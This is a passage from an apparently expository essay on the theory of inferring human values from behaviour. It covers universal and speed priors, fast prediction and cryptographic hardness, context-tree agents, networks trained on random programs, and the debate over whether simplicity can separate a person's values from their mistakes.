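| Errors on the output of a fast deterministic program | Grow logarithmically | Grow logarithmically |
| Guarantee for random sources | None known | Yes, for fast sources |
| Time to compute, for any data | Exponential in the length of the data | At most doubly exponential |
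| Time to compute, when a fast deterministic program produced the data | Polynomial | At most exponential |

Filan and colleagues derive a limit of more than 2^200 steps for Schmidhuber's prior on 100 bits of arbitrary data. They also prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can closely approximate either prior on all data. If one could, a fast program could use it to output the opposite of the prior's prediction at every bit, but the prior makes only logarithmically many errors on the output of such programs.

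Schmidhuber's prior is therefore quick to compute in the case that matters least here, because records of human behaviour are noisy. The philosopher Sven Neth has pointed out a further drawback of approximations in general, which is that those built on different reference machines need not converge. The work on speed priors concerns prediction. *Agents and Devices* comes closest to applying it to goal inference, with a time-penalised version of its universal observer, but Orseau and colleagues did not run that version.

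### Whether fast universal prediction is possible

A program can defeat a predictor by running it and always outputting the bit to which it assigns lower probability. A predictor can still have a guarantee that excludes such programs if it is given more time than the sources it predicts. Suppose the guarantee covers sources that take at most t steps, and the predictor takes t³. A program that ran the predictor would need more than t steps, so the guarantee would not cover it.

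Hirahara and Nanashima (2025), in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, prove that if computers can quickly approximate time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, then one algorithm can predict every source that runs in t steps, and do so in time polynomial in t. The time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it within t steps. It can be computed by running every short program for t steps, but that takes exponential time.

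They also work out how much data this would take. Suppose that describing the source takes s bits, and that the predicted probabilities should be within ε of the true ones on all but a fraction δ of occasions. One version of the algorithm needs on the order of s/(ε²δ) observations. Even a predictor with unlimited time needs on the order of s/ε² + s/δ. For a source with a billion-bit description, and ε and δ both at 0.1, the second formula gives about 100 billion observations, ignoring constants. That many are needed to handle every possible billion-bit source, so a predictor might need far fewer for a person. But the figure indicates how much data a predictor could need if it assumed nothing about people except the length of their description.

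The required approximation probably does not exist. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020) proves that time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity is hard to compute for a noticeable share of strings if and only if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is a well-known candidate, because no one has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from their product. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Identify ‘Master Problem’ Underlying All Cryptography* (2022) explains that secure cryptography would be impossible without one-way functions.

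A cipher can stretch a 128-bit key into a million bits that look like coin tosses. A short program containing the cipher and the key prints all of them, so Solomonoff induction would soon predict them almost perfectly. A fast predictor that could do the same would break the cipher. According to Hirahara and Nanashima, a fast universal predictor that works for typical sources exists only if one-way functions do not. Their own theorem covers every source, not just typical ones, but needs a stronger assumption.

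Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems have no fast solution method even though proposed answers are quick to check. In December 2026, Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* described the P versus NP question as still open.

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about the difficulty of a standard logic problem called 3-SAT. OpenAI's proof is machine-checked. The two researchers who first proposed the hypothesis, whose reactions appear in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, are helping to organise an independent review. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* points out that the new 3-SAT algorithm still takes more than polynomial time. The algorithm also doesn't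 directly provide a fast way to find short programs, because the usual translation of that search into 3-SAT needs new variables for every step a program runs, which can easily cancel the saving.

Cryptographers are also studying what follows if time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity is hard to compute only in the worst case. In *One-Way Functions and Boundary Hardness of Randomized Time-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity*, Liu and Pass ask whether this would guarantee that one-way functions exist. Liu, Mazor and Pass (2026) study related consequences in *Cryptographic Implications of Worst-Case Hardness of Time-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity*.

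If encryption is secure, no fast method can predict everything that a fast program might produce. A method that fails on encrypted messages could still learn what people value, since nobody has to predict an encrypted message to know what Ben wants for dinner.

Hirahara and Nanashima give an algorithm that relies on no unproven assumption. It divides the data into short blocks and lets programs read all the earlier blocks. It then runs random programs until one reproduces the current block so far, and uses that program's next bit as its prediction. If the block so far is ten bits long, this takes about a thousand attempts times a constant. Whenever any polynomial-time algorithm can predict the next bit to a fixed accuracy, this one can too. They warn that the constant may make the algorithm too slow to use.

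### Context trees and an agent that plays games

A designer can gain much more speed by considering fewer hypotheses. Context-tree weighting, which Frans Willems and colleagues published in 1995, assumes that the probability of the next bit depends only on recent bits, at most D of them. The number that matters can vary. For example, if the last bit is a 1, it might be enough by itself, but if it is a 0, the last three bits might matter. Each such rule corresponds to a tree, and for D = 24 there are more than 2^8,000,000 possible trees. Because the trees share branches, the algorithm can compute an exact Bayesian mixture of them all, with more weight on smaller trees, by updating only 25 nodes for each new bit.

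With D = 1 there are only two models, one that uses the previous bit and one that ignores it, each with half the initial weight. For each context, the algorithm counts the 0s and 1s that have followed and estimates the probability of a 1 as (number of 1s + ½)/(total + 1). Suppose the data are 010101010, and take the first bit as given. The model that ignores the previous bit gives the other eight bits a probability of about 0.0011. The model that uses it gives them about 0.075, 70 times as much, so its share of the weight rises to 98.6%. The mixture then gives a probability of about 89% that the next bit is a 1.

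Context-tree weighting performs almost as well as the single tree that turns out to be best. Its extra loss, in bits, is at most about the length of that tree's description plus half of log₂ n for each of the tree's branches.

Context-tree weighting loses memory of anything more than D symbols back. In some sequences, the gaps between 1s grow steadily, from one 0 to two, then three, and so on. A short program prints such a sequence, but once the gaps are longer than D, context-tree weighting cannot tell how many 0s have passed, so it cannot predict when the next 1 will come. Human behaviour presumably depends on the distant past far more than this sequence does. For example, someone may buy a present today because of a promise made last spring.

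In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011), Joel Veness and colleagues built an agent on this predictor. The agent replaces AIXI's mixture of all programs with a mixture of context trees that also take its actions into account. To plan, it uses the mixture to simulate many futures and favours the actions that have led to the most reward. It starts without the rules of the game and learns from its observations and rewards.

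One test was rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that played at random, except that it repeated rock whenever it had just won with rock. The best strategy is to play scissors until it loses to rock, then play paper in the next round. With 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, this strategy averages 0.25 points a round, and the agent came close to that. It also came close to the best possible average in tic-tac-toe, several small mazes and Kuhn poker, a three-card game in which perfect play earns the second player an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand.

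The agent did less well in a version of Pac-Man that showed it only part of the maze. The game has about 10^60 possible states. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run away from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

None of this involved inferring goals. The agent exploited its opponent's habit without modeling what the opponent was trying to do, and Veness and colleagues supplied the agent's own goal as a reward. Context trees could serve as the predictive part of an observer like the one in *Agents and Devices*, but someone would still have to supply the part that represents agents.

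### Kosoy's frugal universal prior

Vanessa Kosoy wants a prior that falls between context trees and unrestricted programs in expressiveness. The frugal universal prior she plans to use in her measure of agency would have to be rich enough to describe a realistic world, while still allowing an agent to predict and plan nearly optimally in polynomial time.

Limiting the running time of the programs in Solomonoff's prior removes those that never finish, which makes the resulting agent computable but not efficient. The remaining programs still include ciphers, and exact Bayesian updating would have to distinguish their output from coin tosses, which no fast algorithm can do if encryption is secure. The agent also has to plan, and finding a good plan can be hard even when each hypothesis is easy to simulate.

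Researchers have fast methods for worlds with few states, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of objects. Twenty objects that can each be in one of ten conditions give 10^20 combinations. Kosoy concludes that a realistic agent has to exploit structure, such as parts of the world that are separate in space or processes that run at different speeds. She proposes replacing ordinary programs with a "compositional" language that builds large models out of small ones and keeps the computation needed for planning manageable.

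In 2023 she had three starting points and thought the answer might combine them. The first, compositional polytope-MDPs, joins parts that don't interact and arranges processes in a hierarchy of timescales. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard reinforcement learning model of states, actions and rewards.) The time needed to find the best policy grows polynomially with the length of the description, not with the number of combined states. If a kitchen and a garden have 1,000 states each and don't affect each other, the agent can consider 2,000 states instead of a million pairs. People may be harder to divide up, since Ben's hunger affects his temper, which affects what he buys.

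The second, string machines, builds models from diagrams of connected parts. The full version can represent any program, but there are natural ways to restrict it. The third, infra-Bayesian logic, combines logic with a form of probability that allows for uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. Kosoy had not yet fully defined what its formulas mean, and had only hints that a simple version might be easier to compute with than ordinary logic.

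She has also conjectured that a time-limited version of Solomonoff's prior might still be usable with a weaker guarantee. An agent that has to guess a random 20-bit password needs about half a million attempts on average, however well it reasons, so a reasonable guarantee has to allow for those attempts. A cipher's key is similarly patternless, so a guarantee could also allow for the difficulty of finding it, while still requiring the agent to learn everything else quickly.

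The frugal prior is still a research goal, and nobody can yet infer values with it. Manifund's *theoretical research of inductive reasoning building on lta* proposes building on Kosoy's compositional languages and looking for a better measure of simplicity than Kolmogorov complexity. One aim is to infer the goals of AI agents more precisely.

### Training networks on random programs

Kosoy thinks it plausible that deep-learning algorithms, such as the transformers behind most language models, already learn with something like a frugal universal prior. If so, engineers have found by experiment the kind of prior she is trying to define. She thinks a theory of deep learning might also lead to that definition, but developing one is not among her priorities.

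Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tried to produce a universal predictor by training networks on the output of random programs. The earlier example with four programs, where a 0 follows 0101 with probability 9/11, shows why this could work. If a computer repeatedly picked one of the four programs at random according to their weights, 9/11 of the outputs that began with 0101 would continue with a 0. A network trained to predict these outputs would do best by giving a 0 after 0101 a probability of 9/11, and it could do this without running the programs itself. With all programs instead of four, the best possible network would reproduce Solomonoff induction.

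That conclusion requires unlimited data, a network large enough to represent the answer, and a training process that finds it. The experiment also had to limit its programs, which were written in a language with seven instructions, to 1,000 steps, 200 memory cells and 256 symbols of output. The researchers proved that, under mild conditions, the mixture remains universal as long as every program keeps some chance of being drawn. They could therefore make useful programs more common in the training data without losing universality in principle. Adjusting the odds raised the yield of interesting programs by a factor of 137.

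The researchers trained five kinds of network, in three sizes each. Four were recurrent networks, which process a sequence one symbol at a time: a plain one, one with an added memory stack, one with an added memory tape, and an LSTM, which is designed to retain information for longer. The fifth was a transformer, which can look back at the whole sequence at once. Each network was trained on 64 million sequences. The main measure was regret, the number of extra bits of loss compared with a predictor that knows the true source.

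In the first experiment, random context trees generated the data, so context-tree weighting was the best possible predictor. The largest transformer and largest LSTM matched it. This is good evidence that a network can learn to behave like a Bayesian mixture over a huge number of hypotheses, at least when the hypotheses are simple. The second experiment used 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, and the largest transformer did best by a clear margin.

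The ideal predictor for data from random programs is uncomputable, so the researchers used a loose benchmark based on shortened versions of the programs that produced the data. All the networks beat it, and larger ones generally did better. The output of longer programs was harder to predict. Networks trained only on random programs also transferred some of what they learned to the other tests, although the transformers' accuracy on the algorithmic tasks improved only slightly.

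The transformers did badly on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, while the LSTMs did best. Solomonoff induction is not limited to a particular sequence length, so the transformers had evidently not learned the general method. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee universality for any of their networks.

In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025), Peter Bloem also trained models on randomly generated computations. He found that they could predict several kinds of real data without further training, and that larger models predicted better. When trained further on real data, the models learned faster and generalised better than models trained from scratch.

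No task in *Learning Universal Predictors* required a network to infer a goal. Random programs are also unlikely to teach a network much about people. A random program could in principle print the works of Shakespeare, but the chance of drawing one that does is tiny. The researchers observe that language models have an advantage here because they learn from text that people wrote.

### Language models as compressors

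Any predictor can compress data through arithmetic coding, which stores a symbol in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the predictor gave it. A symbol with probability 0.125 takes three bits, and one with probability 0.9 takes about 0.15. Training a language model to predict text therefore also trains it to compress text. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest possible compressed version, so some researchers regard language models as rough approximations of Solomonoff induction.

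Grégoire Delétang and colleagues tested how general this ability is in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023). Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text, compressed image fragments to 43.4% of their original size and speech recordings to 16.4%. PNG, a standard image format, compressed the images to 58.5%, and FLAC, a standard audio format, compressed the speech to 30.3%. Chinchilla had evidently learned to find patterns in data very different from text.

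These figures exclude the size of the model, which Kolmogorov complexity includes as part of the program. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, far more than it saved on about one gigabyte of test data, so it compresses any small dataset very poorly once its own size is counted.

A fairer method starts with an untrained network and compresses the data in blocks, training the network on each block before compressing the next. The receiver can repeat the training, so the sender doesn't have to send the parameters. Hirahara and Nanashima cite a 2018 study by Blier and Ollivier in which deep networks compressed their training data very well by this measure. As a theoretical counterpart, Hirahara and Nanashima prove that a fast algorithm can predict the next bit of a sequence to any fixed accuracy if and only if short, fast programs can compress the sequence block by block,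 given the earlier blocks.

This result supports treating compression as a test of prediction, but it doesn't show that any actual language model is close to the ideal. Hirahara and Nanashima describe their own algorithm as optimal in theory but perhaps too slow to use. They describe language models as good in practice but perhaps not optimal, and ask whether some algorithm could be both optimal and practical.

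Language models are the only predictors of these kinds that researchers have tested extensively on human judgements. How well they compress data is a poor guide to whether they understand people's reasons. If a record contained only people's approval of the whistleblowing doctor, a model with the wrong account of motives, like those Wu and Dreher tested, could compress it as well as a model with the right one.

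## Whether simplicity can separate values from mistakes

Solomonoff induction's preference for short programs is a mathematical version of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are more likely to be true. A universal method for learning values would presumably rely on it to distinguish what Ben wants from his mistakes. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that simplicity can't do this, even for an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. They prove part of their argument and support the rest with evidence about human judgement. Most later disagreement is about the unproven part.

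### Five explanations of one shopper

In the paper's setting, an observer knows how the world responds to a person's actions and knows the person's whole policy π. The observer wants to split the policy into a planner p, which includes all the person's biases and lapses, and a reward function R. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π, meaning that the planner turns that reward function into exactly that behaviour.

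Suppose Ben takes anchovies when he is in a hurry and tuna when he has time. The obvious explanation is that he wants tuna but grabs the nearest can when he is in a hurry. The table compares this "careless" explanation with four others.

| Explanation | How the planner chooses | Rewards in a hurry (anchovies, tuna) | Rewards with time (anchovies, tuna) | What a machine serving this reward would buy |
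|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | Nearest can in a hurry, otherwise the highest reward | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | Always tuna |
| Fully rational | Always the highest reward | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Anchovies in a hurry, otherwise tuna |
| Perverse | Always the lowest reward | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Tuna in a hurry, otherwise anchovies |
| Indifferent | By a fixed rule that ignores reward | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Anything |
| Careless and perverse | Nearest can in a hurry, otherwise the lowest reward | 0, −1 | 0, −1 | Always anchovies |

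All five explanations predict the same purchases, so no purchase could show which is right.

Mindermann and Armstrong generalise this into a "no free lunch" theorem, a name for results showing that a method can't succeed without assumptions. For any policy π and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π, because a planner can always output π whatever reward function it is given. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function. They see this as an instance of David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

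A cautious machine might hope to limit the damage by choosing actions that are acceptable under every reward function. Define the regret of a policy as the reward it misses compared with the best possible policy. A 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues shows that, for any policy π the machine follows,

max over R of Regret(π, R) ≥ ½ × (the largest regret that any policy has under any R).

Buying a single can, either tuna or anchovies, shows where the half comes from. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the worst possible regret is 2. A machine that settles on tuna risks a regret of 2, since tuna might be worth −1 and anchovies 1. Tossing a coin reduces the worst-case expected regret to 1, the lowest the machine can achieve.

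### How long each explanation is

Results of this kind usually no longer apply once the observer assumes that simpler explanations are more probable. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore measure the Kolmogorov complexity of each pair.

Their proof starts with the shortest compatible pair, whatever it happens to be. Suppose that it takes 1,000,000 bits. Running its planner on its reward function gives the policy, and the instruction to do this might take 20 bits, so the policy has a description of at most 1,000,020 bits. Each of the degenerate explanations needs only that description and a little extra code:

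- The indifferent explanation needs a planner that follows the policy whatever the reward, and a reward of zero.
- The fully rational explanation needs a reward function that runs the policy and gives 1 for the action it chooses and 0 for any other, and a planner that loops through the actions to find the highest reward.
- The perverse explanation needs the same code with two minus signs.

The lengths below are invented, but they show how the argument works.

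| Description | Length in bits |
|---|---|
| Shortest compatible pair | 1,000,000 |
| The policy alone | At most 1,000,020 |
| Indifferent | At most 1,000,050 |
| Fully rational | At most 1,000,120 |
| Perverse | At most 1,000,140 |
| The sensible explanation, if Mindermann and Armstrong's conjecture is right | 1,100,000 |
| The sensible explanation with both signs reversed | Within 20 bits of the sensible one |

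Mindermann and Armstrong call a programming language reasonable if steps like these never add more than a small number of bits, c. They prove that, in such a language, the three degenerate pairs are all at most c bits longer than the shortest pair, and that reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function changes a pair's length by at most c bits.

Neither proof gives the length of the explanation people would consider sensible. Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that it is much longer than the shortest pair. With the lengths in the table, a length-based prior would then favour the indifferent explanation by a factor of at least 2^99,950. In a talk about the result, Armstrong said that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be ones like "humans are fully rational", meaning that every decision is the best one possible.

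Their main argument for the conjecture is that a sensible pair contains a great deal of information about mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to determine how far each offer departed from what the person really wanted, and do the same for every other situation, whereas on the fully rational explanation the departure is always zero.

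They also argue that behaviour doesn't settle these judgements. Americans and Indians have given systematically different explanations of the same actions, and people disagree about which choices in certain gambles are rational. Some participants in one study changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer values from behaviour without finding one.

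Penalising slow programs doesn't change the result much. The indifferent explanation takes no longer to run than the policy. The fully rational one looks slower, because the planner has to run the policy once for each action, but a planner with access to the reward function's code could detect this case and run the policy only once. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude all three degenerate explanations. But someone could then treat Ben as indifferent in some situations and fully rational in the others, dividing the complexity between the planner and the reward function in whatever proportion the rule requires.

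### Why more observation doesn't help

Two pairs compatible with the same policy give every observation the same probability, so no amount of data changes the prior odds between them. In ordinary prediction, by contrast, a hypothesis that starts 100 bits behind a rival can become as probable as the rival once the data provide 100 bits of evidence in its favor.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by Armstrong, compares this with a theory on which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could distinguish the angel theory from general relativity, but this doesn't matter to a physicist, who can use either to make the same predictions. It matters a great deal for preferences, because a machine that acts on the wrong ones will behave differently from one that acts on the right ones.

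Inverse reinforcement learning has milder kinds of ambiguity too. Doubling every reward is harmless because it leaves Ben's preferences in the same order. Observers can remove some other ambiguities by watching an optimal agent in many environments. This may not work if they don't know how rational an agent is, because it may make different mistakes in each environment.

Christiano came to a similar conclusion without using program lengths in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, a thought experiment about an observer with unlimited data and computing power. He thinks a simple model of error is good enough for a narrow task such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. A machine meant to do better than people, not just imitate them, needs a model of error to determine which parts of their behaviour to discard. This is why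 he calls that model "the main affair". He expects it to be about as hard to write down as a complete model of human behaviour.

Christiano doubts that science would solve the problem. If researchers found a principled answer to what the human brain optimises, he thinks it would most likely be something like reproductive success, which is not what anyone hopes to learn. He thinks progress in cognitive science could produce a useful answer, but would more probably show that the question was badly defined. This counts somewhat against both the view that a science of people is what's missing and the hope for a universal method.

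### Assumptions that observation can't supply

People routinely judge what others want and when others have made a mistake, and they often agree on these judgments. Because the theorem applies to human observers too, Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share some assumptions beyond simplicity, which they call normative assumptions. These assumptions concern the planner or the reward function, and nobody could derive them from observations alone. Mindermann and Armstrong propose finding a minimal set of them and letting the machine learn the rest from data.

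In one of their examples, a machine shows someone a manipulative advertisement, and the person buys the product. The person may be rational and really want the product after seeing the advertisement, or may never have wanted it but have lost the ability to resist. Both explanations fit everything the person does, with and without the advertisement. An observer who prefers the second explanation is assuming that an advertisement like this doesn't change what people really want.

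Another example is a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only with two particular cards, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls, which ends the hand. She may want to win money and think she is probably ahead, based on the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think she is probably behind, based on his confidence. The two reward functions are exact opposites here, and both explain her call.

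An observer who could see the algorithm in Alice's head might be able to tell whether she had estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. This is some of the paper's best support for studying brains as well as behaviour. But the observer would still have to assume that a certain quantity in her brain is an estimate of her chances of winning, because the variables in a brain aren't labelled.

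A commenter on Armstrong's post about angels gave a harder case. A machine might reasonably infer that a heavy coffee drinker would prefer to drink less. But it might also infer that people who have never tried heroin want it, because they would seek it out after trying it. To reject that inference, the machine needs an assumption about which states of mind reveal what a person values.

*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, another of Armstrong's posts, relates this to Daniel Dennett's idea of treating a system as a rational agent. Dennett treats systems this way to predict what they will do, so successful predictions can justify the treatment. But Armstrong wants to find preferences that a machine should satisfy, and an accurate prediction doesn't show that he has found the right ones.

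Normative assumptions may have to be quite detailed. In an online discussion, Armstrong said that two bits of information would be enough to exclude the three degenerate pairs. But other pairs almost as bad would remain, and he expected that anyone who excluded all of those would have more or less defined the right answer by hand.

### Kokotajlo's defence of Occam's razor

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued in the same discussion that Mindermann and Armstrong's reasoning proves too much. Physicists explain the history of the universe by combining initial conditions with laws. This split also has degenerate versions, such as an empty initial state with a law that lists everything that will happen, or initial conditions that contain all of history with laws that do nothing. Both versions are only slightly longer than the shortest description of history, yet most people still trust Occam's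 razor in physics.

He then points out that the sensible pair might itself be the shortest description of the policy. The proofs don't rule this out. In the example above, the sensible explanation would then take 1,000,000 bits, and the indifferent one, which includes a description of the policy, might take 1,000,050. A length-based prior would favour the sensible explanation by a factor of 2^50, or about a quadrillion. So showing that the degenerate pairs are close to the shortest possible length doesn't show that the prior favours them.

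Kokotajlo doesn't think the arguments for the conjecture fill this gap. Human biases may be very complicated, but that matters only if a shorter program produces the same behaviour without representing them. People have also failed to complete physics, but few take that as evidence that its laws aren't simple.

Armstrong's reply compares the pairs to compressed files. One file unpacks into a picture of the person's behaviour, and another into the same picture plus an intricate picture of the person's biases. The second file has to be longer unless there is a simple way to compute the biases from the behaviour. Kokotajlo answered that the shortest program for an object can reveal facts that the object itself doesn't, without being any longer for it. If the sensible pair is the shortest program for the behaviour, it includes the picture of the biases with no added length. Armstrong accepted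 that there might be a simple way to get from behaviour to biases, but took nobody having found one as evidence that there isn't.

Kokotajlo's objection seems right, but it doesn't settle the factual question of whether the shortest program that reproduces a person is organised into a planner and a reward function. One participant in the discussion would be astonished if people had a reward in their heads and behaved as they do because they pursue it. Kokotajlo also had doubts. He expects the shortest program to have many components, and people to disagree about which of them a machine should serve and which it should improve on. For this reason, rather than those in the paper, he suspects that Occam's razor is insufficient after all.

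He also describes a case in which the razor seems to work. Someone says they care about the poor, but they give little, conspicuously, and to ineffective causes. An observer could credit them with real concern and add a separate excuse for each lapse, or conclude that they mainly want to look caring. The second explanation is simpler, and many people would accept it for that reason.

### Constants that never wash out

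Mindermann and Armstrong submitted a version of the paper to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2018. One reviewer also worried about the constant, because the paper set no upper limit on it. In that version, the number of pairs that counted as among the simplest grew exponentially with the constant, so a large constant would make the result much less impressive. The reviewer also thought the paper made a strong and unjustified assumption that biases remain complex once the policy is known, but found Mindermann and Armstrong's later explanation convincing.

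The choice of language raises a similar problem. Mindermann and Armstrong exclude languages contrived to favour the sensible pair, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. With enough data, a predictor recovers from a poor choice, but more data can't change the odds between pairs compatible with the same behaviour. If one language gives an explanation odds of a billion to one in its favour, another that shifts the relative lengths by 60 bits can make the odds a billion to one against it.

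The sign of the reward function is especially sensitive to such choices. Even if the shortest program for Ben contains his values as a separate part, it might store them as costs for a planner to minimise, as engineers often do in their own programs. A machine that read those costs as rewards would get Ben's values backwards. It would avoid this error if it assumed that people tend to pursue what they want. That assumption takes very few bits to specify, but the machine couldn't learn it from any record of behaviour.

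### Kosoy's uniqueness conjecture

Kosoy's measure of goal-directedness already includes an assumption of this kind, because it gives a high score only to goals that the agent achieves better than short programs do. If Ben's goal were the opposite of what it seems to be, a trivial program would achieve it better than he does, so that goal would score zero or less. The indifferent and fully rational explanations also score about zero or less. The theorem about program lengths therefore doesn't apply directly to her measure.

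Kosoy still has to show that the goal with the highest score is unique, or nearly so. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023), she accepts that a rock has no natural utility function. But she expects an agent's behaviour to determine its utility function when its score is very high, which requires complex behaviour that serves a goal well.

Her conjecture concerns the extreme case of AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent. Suppose that the agent's starting beliefs are known, and that its policy is what AIXI would do for either of two computable utility functions, U₁ and U₂. Kosoy conjectured that the two functions must be locally equivalent. This means that around any history of actions and observations, there are numbers α > 0 and β such that

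U₁ = α U₂ + β

for all histories that share a long enough beginning with it. The two functions would then differ only as Celsius and Fahrenheit do, with a different unit and a different zero, although the conversion could vary from one region of histories to another.

A commenter objected that squaring a utility function with values between 0 and 1 leaves its best outcomes unchanged. Kosoy replied that squaring does change what the agent should do under uncertainty. An agent that values outcomes at 0, 0.6 and 1 prefers a sure 0.6 to an even chance of 0 or 1. After squaring, the sure outcome is worth 0.36 and the gamble is still worth 0.5, so the agent prefers the gamble.

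But the commenter also asked about changing the utility of outcomes the agent would never bring about, such as a strange position in the board game Go. Kosoy conceded that the conjecture as stated was "obviously false". One can choose any action that the ideal agent never performs and assign a utility of zero to every history that follows it. The agent already rejected that action, so making its outcomes worse doesn't change the agent's behaviour. The altered utility function therefore fits the behaviour perfectly, although it may be badly wrong about what the agent values.

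She suggested four possible repairs:

- The utility function could depend only on what the agent observes, and not on its actions.
- The theory could use what she calls instrumental reward functions, which depend on how the agent expects the world to respond to its future actions.
- The conjecture could compare the two functions only on histories that the agent's own policy can produce. She worried that this might not be enough for a machine that is supposed to do better than the agent.
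- The agent could be required to act optimally even after actions that it would never take. She did not know how to extend this condition to imperfect agents.

Another commenter then found a counterexample to the first repair. An agent has two possible actions and sees one of two symbols at each step. Let k be the number of times the first symbol appears before the second one does. One utility function is 1 − 2^(−k) and the other is 1 − 3^(−k), and both equal 1 if the first symbol continues forever. Both favour long runs, so if repeating the first action is the most likely way to extend the run, an ideal agent will always repeat it under either function. But no fixed α and β convert one function into the other near the unending run, because the required α grows by half with each additional symbol.

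The difference would matter to an assistant with more options than the agent. Suppose it could choose between a certain run of two and a gamble with a 40% chance of a run of one and a 60% chance of an unending run. The gamble is worth more than the certain run under the first function (0.8 against 0.75) but less under the second (about 0.87 against about 0.89). The agent behaves the same way under both functions, so the assistant would have to guess which option is better.

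Kosoy's conjecture is meant for agents with an infinite score, but this agent's score is low because its policy is extremely simple. The commenter suspected that the problem remains for complex agents, but had no example. Kosoy has since marked the original conjecture as false and added that other versions might be true.

Another difficulty is that a person's beliefs are unknown. Kosoy notes that an observer who doesn't know an agent's beliefs could expect to recover only the combination of probability and utility. Someone who thinks a flood has a 10% chance and would cost $50 will pay as much to prevent it as someone who thinks it has a 50% chance and would cost $10. This combination isn't enough for a machine meant to correct people's false beliefs, as in her example of the homeopathic pill.

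### What behaviour can identify when the planner is known

Researchers have obtained much more precise results by assuming a particular planner. For a noisily rational agent with a known level of noise and a known environment, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that two reward functions for actions produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ by a term of the form

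Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)],

where Φ gives each state a number, γ is the discount on future rewards, and E is the average over possible next states. This remaining ambiguity is the same however much data the observer has. Observing the agent in several environments can make it less of a problem. Rawat and Rust cite a 2022 proof that if the environments differ from one another in the right way, a reward function learned from them will also work in new environments, even if the observer can't identify it completely.

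Some random mistakes help an observer learn what a person values. If a shopper always takes anchovies, the observer learns only that the shopper prefers them to tuna. If the shopper takes them 88% of the time, and the observer knows that β is 1, the formula for noisy rationality implies that anchovies are worth 2 more than tuna. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on such randomness to identify rewards, and its theory excludes experts who never vary. The theory also covers experts whose behaviour fits a reward function slightly different from their real one. In that case, the learned reward works about as well in new environments as the expert does. This result is encouraging for small departures from the model, but less so for people who make large, systematic mistakes.

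*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025) examines whether a better rule for choosing among compatible reward functions would help. No rule based only on behaviour can give the right answer for every possible person. Suppose two people have different values but behave identically. Any such rule, including "choose the simplest", gives the same answer for both, so it must be wrong about at least one. If an approximate answer is enough, a rule can choose something between the two people's values, but its error for at least one of them will still be at least half the distance between those values.

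This argument doesn't depend on the choice of language or the size of a constant, so it is in some ways stronger than Mindermann and Armstrong's. Kokotajlo's hope could still be correct, because the simplest explanation might be right for all real people. But that would be a fact about people that their behaviour could not confirm.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that when the assumed planner is wrong, the method still has a definite reward function to find, but it need not be the agent's own. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies the same kind of ambiguity in an agent's model of the world. Observers who can't fully identify that model may be able to work out only a set of actions the agent might take when its environment changes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* drops the usual assumption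 that a person's policy stays fixed, which is more realistic for someone still finding out what they like.

### How much has to be assumed

Mindermann and Armstrong are right that complete knowledge of a person's behaviour and a preference for short programs are not enough to determine what that person values. A method also needs some assumption about how goals produce behaviour, and if that assumption is wrong, more observations won't necessarily reveal the error. The stronger claim, that the sensible explanation is much longer than the degenerate ones, is plausible but unproven.

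Nobody has shown that the extra assumptions must be long, or that they must be about humans in particular. The assumption "agents are usually good at getting what they want" is short and applies equally to Kosoy's Zerg. It is enough to reject the idea that Ben is trying to avoid the food he buys. But it does not determine whether, when he is in a hurry, he takes anchovies by mistake or because he likes them at such times, since both explanations are short and make him reasonably competent.

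## Whether a model of human error can be assumed or must be learned

To decide whether Ben's hurried purchases are mistakes, an observer needs a model of how people err. Researchers can write this model by hand, using findings from psychology, or train a machine to learn it from data. The main worry is how much damage a small error does if the model is handwritten, and how much researchers still have to supply if it is learned.

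### Nine days to write a paper

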